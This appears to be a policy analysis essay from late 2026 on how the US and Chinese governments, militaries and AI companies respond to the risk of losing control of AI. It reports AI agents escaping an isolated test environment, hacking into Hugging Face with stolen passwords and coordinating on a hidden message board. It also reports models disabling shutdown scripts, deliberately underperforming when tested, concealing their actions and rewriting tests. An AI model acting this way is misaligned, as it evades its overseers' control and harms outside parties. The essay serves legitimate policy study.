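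The members of Congress best placed to demand changes knew little about how the military was using AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that leaders of the House Armed Services Committee did not clearly understand AI's role in the Iran war. The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, said, "My plate is full already, I'm not looking for detail like that."

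### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes what happened. OpenAI had given a cybersecurity test to two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found previously unknown software flaws and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a computer with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face held the answers to the test, and got in using stolen passwords and more such flaws. They accessed a limited set of internal data and credentials.

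METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. CNAS thought the agents were trying to cheat, but METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. Either way, they were misaligned, because they pursued an objective that OpenAI had not intended. Poor containment let that misalignment cause harm outside the company.

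OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face described it publicly about a week later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is cited by CNAS as pointing out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those they can keep within their own systems. The ship incident fits this pattern, since the military stopped before it harmed anyone outside and the public heard nothing for months.

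CNAS recommended mandatory reporting of AI incidents, including those involving models a company uses only internally. The government had no oversight of what these internal models could do, which in early 2026 was about two months ahead of what public models could do. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in June to require disclosure of serious AI incidents, but that was before the break-in, so the bill is not evidence that the accident changed minds.

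### What the White House asked of companies

The White House reacted quickly. By 5 August, it was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc", while technology companies offered ideas to keep their federal contracts going. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a containment system could help an attacker defeat it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies keep their promises or whether officials asked for enough.

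On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter, so the Accord isn't limited to AI that greatly exceeds human ability. The companies committed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the Accord sets no penalties for breaking those commitments.

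The July break-in was one of several reasons for alarm by then. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins during its own testing. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but three weeks after that resignation, so it is hard to say how much the July break-in contributed.

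On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may begin work a month before they know what standards to apply. The companies will also pay the auditors' fees, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid harsh verdicts.

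A stricter system would give somebody the power to act on what the auditors find. In the worked example from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. These figures are judgements, but they show why the cap matters. Under the Accord, an auditor who finds too much risk can report it, but there is no penalty that would make the company stop.

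### Three bills in Congress

Congress could make safety rules compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table shows the main ways they would differ in a case like the July break-in.

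| Proposal | What sets it apart | Likely effect in a case like July's |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator could block a dangerous model, but companies would have no federal standard to meet when they contain models during tests |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Approval could come too late for a model that escapes before its release |
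| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators might notice an escape sooner, and the developer would be liable to the victim |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing what went wrong in July. It is also the only one of the three that would let the government limit the speed of progress, which, in Gan's model, matters more than audits. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, when the models that caused alarm in 2026 would be long out of date.

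California sued OpenAI in November without waiting for Congress to act, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

None of the three bills would do much to prevent another ship incident. Even if a regulator approved a chatbot that is right 99 times in 100, an analyst could still send a wrong answer up the chain of command without checking it. Unless Congress writes rules for them too, only the armed forces and intelligence agencies can control how their staff use AI.

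### Whom the measures bind

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Duties for AI companies | Duties for the armed forces and intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret safety measures | Terms secret | Yes, but the public cannot see them | None known |
| White House Accord and its deadlines | Voluntary | Yes, for the six signatories | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yes | None in Transformer's account |
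| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Yes | None in Transformer's account |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | None in Transformer's account |
| White House assurance rules of June | In force | Yes, as suppliers | Yes |
| Defence act's model assessments | Law, with assessments due by January 2028 | Indirectly, as suppliers | Yes, for the Pentagon |

The new measures could still affect the armed forces through the models they buy. Hegseth wants models ready for military use within 30 days of their public release, so if the MONITOR Act delayed a release, it would also push back that deadline. But a company might supply an unreleased model to an intelligence agency first, so the effect would depend on whether the law counted that as a release. The Accord's auditors could also have trouble examining military versions, because they would need security clearances for a model that the Pentagon had trained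 on secret data.

### Fear or a double standard

These reactions suggest that Washington has become more careful, but its fear of AI probably still doesn't outweigh its haste. The Straits Times notes that President Trump and some of his allies opposed drastic curbs on AI development even after the September warnings. His administration did persuade fierce competitors to accept outside audits, which is a real change, but nobody in the government accepted a delay. The Accord leaves companies free to develop AI as fast as they like, and Hegseth announced his Autonomous Warfare Command the day after they signed it.

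Biddle favours the other reading, that the state makes demands of companies that it doesn't make of itself. He complains that politicians and journalists are transfixed by the possibility of rogue AI, while few ask the Pentagon the same questions. He goes too far in suggesting that the ship incident could have led to human extinction, since a boarding would have had to escalate into a large nuclear war. He also gives too little weight to the July break-in, which showed that misaligned AI can already do harm. But almost all the new demands do fall on companies.

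In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that AI companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that people could use as weapons, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). He was talking about cyberweapons and misuse rather than misalignment. Michael also oversees the board that can waive many of the Pentagon's own testing rules.

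It makes sense to start with companies because they train the most advanced models, the July failure happened at one of them, and a safer commercial model is also safer for its military users. The White House's assurance rules and the defence act bind the Pentagon, whereas the Accord is voluntary, so on paper the Pentagon's obligations are firmer than the companies'. But both sets of rules came before the July break-in, and there is no public evidence that the ship incident influenced the assurance rules, which the president signed in June.

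The larger difference is who checks the AI systems, and when. The White House wants companies to have outside auditors by the end of December 2026. The Pentagon has another year to assess its major AI systems and will use a framework written by its own team. It has also halved the staff of its independent testing office. The Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general can investigate afterwards, but they don't approve systems before soldiers use them.

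The accidents have therefore made Washington somewhat more careful about what happens inside AI companies, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how it uses AI itself. If a misaligned agent behaved on a classified network as OpenAI's agents did in July, the public might not find out. The agent might not harm any outside company that could raise the alarm, and the officials who discovered it could classify what they had found.

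## What do the Chinese government and army say about losing control of AI?

In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, said that AI should "always remain under human control". A government gives up nothing by saying this, and one that intended to race would also have reason to say it. Guidance to companies requires a small sacrifice and a law that delayed Chinese products would require a large one, so such a law would be much better evidence of concern.

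Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China's leaders seriously fear losing control of AI. If frightened leaders would give Xi's speech 95 percent of the time and unconcerned ones 80 percent of the time, the speech raises the observer's estimate only to about 54 percent. If frightened leaders would pass a strict law to prevent loss of control 40 percent of the time and unconcerned ones 5 percent of the time, the law alone would raise the estimate from 50 to about 89 percent. There is no public sign that China had passed such a law by late 2026.

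### Speeches by Chinese leaders

Xi's best-known remarks on the subject date from 25 April 2025, when he chaired a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of about two dozen top leaders. It was the group's first study session on AI since October 2018. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the official summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for faster lawmaking and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, in order to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI".

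Only one of the summary's six paragraphs on his speech is mainly about risk. Most of the rest are about how China can "win superiority" in AI through better chips, research, data and education.

The Chinese wording is also ambiguous. *Anquan*, the word for safety, can also mean security, and officials use it for problems ranging from hacking to politically sensitive content. *Kekong* means controllable, but in the same speech Xi asked for AI chips and software that are *zizhu kekong*, or "autonomously controllable". This means that no foreign government can cut China off from them. An official who calls for controllable AI may therefore be thinking of American export controls rather than AI that resists its operators.

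Xi had already asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The newsletter AI Safety in China says the themes of the 2025 session were not new, but that the session was a strong signal that top leaders were paying more attention to both development and safety. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of scholars' comments on the session, writes that Beijing has concentrated on spreading AI through the economy instead of backing a few chosen companies to build human-level AI. If that is right, Chinese leaders have less reason to give up safety to finish first than the race models assume.

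Xi's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 is harder to read as a remark about chips. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) treats it as a sign that a worry once confined to technical documents had reached the highest level of Chinese politics.

### Technical guidance

Those documents come from TC260, a standards committee that works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

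| Version | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance |
| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have reportedly refused to shut down, hidden their abilities and broken into outside systems |

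Under version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), people should keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's operation. Developers should build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and should leave sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data. A circuit breaker might cut an AI agent's network connection as soon as the agent tried to copy itself to another computer.

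These are mostly ways to stop a misaligned system, not to align it, and they fail if the system can disable them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) mentions industry reports of models that altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to stop. Other models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.

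TC260 blames some unsafe behaviour on insufficient alignment during training, which leaves a model unable to absorb its safety rules. It also warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of its progress will exceed what they can foresee and control. The White House's June memorandum on national security AI requires systems to be steerable, but TC260 describes more concretely how an unsteerable one might behave.

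However, the committee calls innovation and development the "first priority" of AI governance, while making preventing risks its starting point and its goal. A regulator could therefore quote the committee to justify either faster development or more caution. The catalogue of risks also covers much more than dangerous AI. In one entry, the committee complains that certain countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, so a Chinese agency could claim to be improving AI safety by buying domestic chips.

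The framework is voluntary. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the news service of China's state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. That gives companies a reason to follow it, especially because Chinese regulators have wide discretion. Sheehan and Singer say China tends to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does. Within ten days of publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

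Testing has not kept up. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a data and technology centre under the internet regulator, said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed professionals to regularly test models' safety guardrails and check open-source components for hidden backdoors. An official had little to gain from admitting this on state media, so his remark is better evidence than a general promise to be safe.

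In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies went further with guidelines on AI agents, which name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, and users are to keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines concern systems already on sale, and companies can act on them before anyone knows whether superintelligence is possible.

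### What the law requires

China's binding AI rules are mostly about what AI tells the public. The main one, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. It requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or endangers national security. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that the main purpose of the binding rules so far had been to control politically sensitive content.

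A technical standard that TC260 published in February 2024 shows what such an assessment involves. A provider must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of them, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions that it should answer. A chatbot could meet both requirements and still rewrite a programmer's tests instead of fixing the software, because neither sample would reveal that behavior.

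The Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company or the army could therefore run a powerful model in its own laboratory without being subject to them. OpenAI's agents exposed the same gap in the United States in July 2026, when an unreleased model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Two other rules come closer to addressing loss of control. Under ethics rules in force since December 2023, outside experts must review research on highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk. That could cover a system for running a chemical plant, but an ethics committee cannot tell from a research plan what objective the finished system will learn. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and safety supervision,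 but leaves the details to later rules.

China has discussed a general AI law for years. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI affairs, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, which suggests that it was still some way from passing any.

Enforcement follows the law's priorities. In April 2025 the internet regulator began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign's targets included unregistered services, tools that clone voices or undress people in photographs, and AI-made rumours. This is good evidence that the Chinese state can act quickly against AI companies when it wants to. There is no comparable public case of the state punishing a developer for a model that evaded human control.

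Content rules might help alignment indirectly, since they require companies to employ people who test models and to build systems that can block them. But those testers learn to look for forbidden answers, and a model can deceive its operator about a failed task without producing anything a censor would object to.

### Reactions to the American warnings

In September 2026, Chinese officials had to respond publicly to Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development, in which he also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security.

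The first official answer was hostile. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest. He was answering a question about both the slowdown and Amodei's remarks on China, so he may have been rejecting the remarks more than the slowdown.

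He was more specific the next day, according to 观察者网's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). He said that measures against loss of control must improve more promptly as the technology develops faster, and pointed to version 3.0 of the framework, which had come out the day before. He added that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the UN should be the main channel. The framework appears every September, so its timing does not show that the American warnings prompted it. But its contents do reflect American events. TC260 mentions models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores, which closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in, though the committee does not name OpenAI.

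China's security ministry was worried instead about AI in a rival's hands. On 13 September its head, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. That kind of fear can make a government hurry as easily as it can make it careful.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told The News International for *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to an AI pause shaped by American companies. This is weak evidence that the Chinese government doesn't fear losing control of AI. A pause that began while American companies were ahead could preserve their lead, so a careful Chinese government would want to know the terms first. President Trump, meanwhile, complained of a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Officials in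 both countries could therefore dismiss warnings about losing control as helping the other side.

### Talks with the United States

The Chinese and US governments held one round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. They returned to the subject during trade consultations in September 2026, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November.

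The US and China described their agreement differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the White House's name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's announcement used "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but a reader of the American version could easily think that China had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people.

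The incident channel is more useful than another statement of principle, because officials could use it in an emergency. When American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, a call to Beijing might have exposed the error sooner. But the channel only works if both governments are willing to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. The announcement also leaves unclear whether the channel covers military incidents, and whether a government must report a loss of control that has not yet spread beyond its borders.

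### Doubts among Chinese military writers

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Communist Party's armed forces, publishes much less about its AI than the Pentagon does, but its officers and researchers write in professional journals. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews 59 Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare from 2017 to 2022, written by people in the armed forces, defence companies and universities.

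Bresnick found that many of them doubted whether China was ready to use military AI well. Several of their worries bear on alignment:

- Commanders may be unable to trust systems whose reasoning they cannot follow.
- The PLA lacks good military data, partly because it has not fought a major war since 1979.
- It also lacks mature standards and methods for testing AI systems.
- Enemies could deceive the systems or corrupt their data.
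- AI that acts too quickly could escalate a crisis before people can intervene.

The lack of data makes the risk in the fuel-truck example worse. An army with few pictures of real enemy launchers may have to train its system on exercises or simulations, where misleading patterns are common. It also has few real cases that would reveal the mistake.

The articles show what some specialists thought before ChatGPT. These specialists did not decide policy, and researchers who want money for testing have a reason to stress how badly the army needs it. But the specialists wrote for Chinese readers, in journals that foreign diplomats seldom see, so they probably weren't feigning doubts for a foreign audience.

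The South China Morning Post reported that in July 2025 the *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, also warned that humanoid robots in combat could kill indiscriminately, and called for research into their ethical and legal problems. At the UN in September 2026, the Chinese diplomat Sun Lei urged governments to approach military AI cautiously, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

China's formal position on autonomous weapons is weaker than these warnings suggest. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, which it identified by five features: they are lethal, they act without any human involvement throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature comes close to a definition of misalignment. But if a weapon must have all five to be banned,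 an army can avoid the ban by adding an off switch, even if nobody would have time to use it.

### What the army buys

Procurement requests are better evidence of the army's priorities than journal articles, because purchases cost money. The thousands of PLA requests in the Georgetown analysis show that the army sought AI for combat vehicles and targeting despite doubts about trust and data. The requests do not show how the army tests the systems it receives, and the most sensitive projects are probably secret.

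CSET researchers also studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defence firms and research institutes won many of the contracts, but about three quarters of the suppliers with more than one contract were companies with no reported state ownership. The PLA therefore depends partly on how carefully private suppliers work.

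Some People's Liberation Army (PLA) projects use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had found a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning a model from its rival Alibaba. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI to drive itself on support missions at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based planning system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours.

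These claims came from people with a product or project to promote, and a tender does not prove that soldiers use the result. If the planning system works as described, though, an officer who spent one minute on each scenario would need almost seven days to check what it produced in less than a minute. The officer would have to check a small sample instead, and could easily miss a bias that appears only across many plans.

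Downloadable models also change who is responsible for alignment. The Pentagon had to negotiate with Anthropic over how it could use Claude, but an army that downloads a model needs no one's permission and can train away its refusals. The developer may never learn that the model misbehaved, so the army has to find and fix the fault itself. Bresnick's sources thought testing was one of the Chinese army's weaknesses.

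### The Party commands the gun

PLA officers swear loyalty to the Communist Party. Mao Zedong explained the principle in 1938, saying that the Party commands the gun and "the gun must never be allowed to command the Party". The Party controls the armed forces through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Within units, political commissars share authority with commanders, and Party committees make the major decisions.

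Analysts have drawn two opposite predictions from this doctrine. One is that the Party will distrust autonomous weapons. A commissar can study an officer's record, listen for disloyal talk and block a promotion, but nobody can do the same with a large AI model. If the Party will not let a colonel act without supervision, it should be even less willing to let a machine do so. On this view, the doctrine gives the Party a reason either to pay for alignment or to keep machines under close human control.

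The other prediction is that the Party will prefer machines to officers it cannot trust. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused an order to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and a military court sent him to prison. An obedient machine would have followed the order. Corruption is a more recent worry. Xi has removed many senior officers since 2023, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the army's highest-ranking general. A machine would not take bribes or join a faction, although the people who program it might.

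Concerns about officers' competence lead to the same conclusion as concerns about their loyalty. In official writing, the army has long complained of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. An army that thinks this of its commanders would find an AI planning system attractive. But the same officers would be poor judges of the system's advice, and might follow a misaligned system because they had no better idea.

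Public evidence does not show which prediction is right, and both could be. The Party might welcome AI that helps headquarters watch and direct its units while refusing to allow autonomous weapons in the field. This would suit its wish for central control, but it would put AI close to the most important decisions, where a planning system with the wrong objective could do more harm than a drone that does not follow orders.

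Under the doctrine, the Party would also want an aligned system to obey the Party centre even if a local commander ordered otherwise. Such a system must recognise whose orders count. If engineers got this wrong, they could build a system that sometimes ignores its operators by design, and a tester would struggle to tell whether a refusal was a political safeguard or a fault.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

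On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had made that commitment together. Both governments said the presidents also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

China gave up little by agreeing to the statement, which is not a treaty and includes no inspections. The Party insists on controlling the army, so it was never likely to give a computer control of its nuclear weapons. Yet two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a declaration by some 60 countries at a conference in Seoul that also called for human control of nuclear weapons. Its agreement in Lima was therefore a small change of position, or a sign that it preferred to make the promise directly to its main rival.

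The commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it, and neither government has promised to keep AI out of its warning systems. According to the Pentagon, China is moving some of its nuclear forces towards launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's missiles land. If Xi had ten minutes to decide, and an AI system that combines radar and satellite data reported an attack, he would still make the decision himself, but with little time to find out whether the system was wrong.

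### Concern or cheap diplomacy

A sceptic can explain most of this record without assuming that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI. Talk of human control makes China look responsible to countries that distrust the United States, and favouring the UN gives China a forum where many of those countries vote. TC260 publishes its framework with an English translation and presented the first version as part of China's global governance initiative. The burdensome measures protect the Party's control of information.

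Sheehan and Singer mostly rejected this explanation for version 2.0. They concluded that its main audience was in China, because the regulator released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, and because Chinese standards bodies had already used the first version to plan new standards. They also judged that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

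Chinese officials may be genuinely concerned about losing control of AI, but less alarmed than American researchers expect. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Someone who believes this will sincerely support circuit breakers, standards and evaluations, but see no need for a pause. Wang Yingchun of the state-backed Shanghai AI laboratory, for instance, told China Daily readers that version 2.0 was a "major leap" because it aimed to keep the technology under human control. If alignment turns out to be hard to test, officials this confident could skimp on it even if their concern is sincere.

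Judged by the same tests, neither country has matched its words with rules for everyone who could lose control of AI.

| Test | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI companies | Binding, but mostly about content and misuse | A voluntary Accord on safety controls and audits; no federal law on loss of control |
| Rules for the armed forces | None known to the public | Binding assurance rules and required assessments of major models |
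| Recent conduct | Thousands of AI products penalised, with no known case about loss of control | Faster military adoption and a smaller independent testing office |

The lack of a Chinese law on loss of control is only modest evidence of indifference, because China often tries out voluntary standards before it legislates, and few countries have such a law. In the earlier example, frightened leaders had only a 40 percent chance of passing one, so if they passed none, the observer's estimate of the chance that they were frightened would fall from 50 to about 39 percent.

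The army's silence is harder to interpret because the PLA keeps much of its ordinary business secret. It may have strict internal rules for testing AI, or it may have nothing beyond the doubts expressed in its journals. If it wanted to reassure Washington, it could publish a testing standard without revealing how any weapon works, as the Pentagon did with its directive on autonomous weapons.

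## What have Chinese AI companies promised, and what have they done?

China's leaders promise that people will keep control of AI, but Chinese law hardly addresses the danger of losing that control. Chinese AI companies work under close official supervision, so their conduct helps show how much the promise means. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that researches AI safety, compares the registration of chatbots to licensing in *AI Safety in China*. It counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024.

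Officials also approach companies directly. In July 2026, they met AI developers to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, according to the risk consultancy RANE's summary of a Reuters report (*China*, 2026). China had introduced new export controls by late October, according to *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). A government with this much influence could also tell companies to test for misalignment, so if companies keep skipping such tests, officials probably haven't asked for them.

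What Chinese AI companies say and do is only indirect evidence about the state. A company may publish a good safety report to please investors or foreign customers, whatever officials want. Officials may not know which tests a company left out. The Chinese army may test its own systems more or less strictly than a chatbot company does. The same reasoning applies to the United States, where the government has left most testing for misalignment to companies.

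### The pledges

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the only Chinese frontier company among them was Zhipu, a start-up that calls itself Z.ai abroad. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and the Carnegie Endowment does not think their absence necessarily meant they were uninterested. By February 2025, more Chinese companies had signed, including MiniMax, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

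Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* and MLex describe the main obligations. Each signatory promised to:

- assess the risks of its models at every stage of their life;
- publish a safety framework, including the circumstances in which it might not deploy a model;
- define when a severe risk would be intolerable;
- "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

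In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, which belongs to a state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says these commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and do safety research, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). AGORA's summary doesn't mention a duty to define an intolerable risk or to stop work on a model, which is the most demanding promise in the Seoul commitments.

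The most detailed Chinese document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Developers who use it consider together where a model runs, who or what might cause harm (such as a criminal or the model itself), and which abilities would make the harm possible. For instance, a model that can write malware is more dangerous if it also has internet access. Under the framework, developers should strengthen safeguards when a model reaches a "yellow line" and stop development or deployment when it reaches a "red line".

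The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines. None crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or for copying themselves. The framework does not bind any company, but it shows that a Chinese state laboratory knows how to test for misalignment, so a lack of methods is a poor excuse for companies that don't test.

Zhipu has not kept its main promise. Signatories of the Seoul text were supposed to share their frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. More than a year later, Zhipu still had not published one, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published frameworks either, but they had not signed the text. The French company Mistral, an original signatory, also fell short, and the institute told it to publish a full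 framework.

### What the companies disclose

The California research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a particular model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Nine of those 31 models had a result available by launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) adds that the researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, though companies may have tested those models privately.

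The 3.6 percent figure may exaggerate the neglect. Companies often release one model in several sizes, so a developer that tested only the largest of ten versions would score 10 percent even if the other nine were too weak to be dangerous. Many of the older models were weak too. Without a matching count for American companies, the figure also does not show a difference between the two countries. The shortage of results at launch is harder to excuse, because a company that lets people download a model cannot take it back if a later test goes badly.

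A published safety result may also have little to do with alignment. Lingua Sinica's newsletter on Chinese AI and media, *China Chatbot 26*, points out that the Communist Party's definitions of "safety" make up a substantial part of the official tests.

### A change in late 2026

Several companies became more careful from August 2026. On 14 August, Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during that time. Zhipu also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

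Zhipu had created much of this danger on purpose. GLM-5.3 used the same base model as its predecessor, and TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes it as an update focused partly on cybersecurity. Zhipu also gave up little by delaying, because it had already launched the model and held back only the downloadable version. The wait may even have sent some customers to its own service. OpenAI and Anthropic made a more lasting sacrifice by requiring organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking.

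Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, went further in publishing evidence. When it launched its Hy4 model on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised to release a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the card ran to 81 pages and included outside evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had published before. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers (Chang, 2026, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*).

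In describing its safety work, Tencent emphasises cybersecurity and biology. Yet an earlier preview of its Hy4 model helped to develop Hy4 by proposing training methods, running experiments and using the results in further rounds. Tencent advertised this as an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". China's technical guidance on AI safety treats signs of self-improvement as a warning, but no Chinese regulator is known to have objected to Tencent's loop.

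Thorbecke lists steps by other companies:

- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and did not release the weights of the more powerful version.

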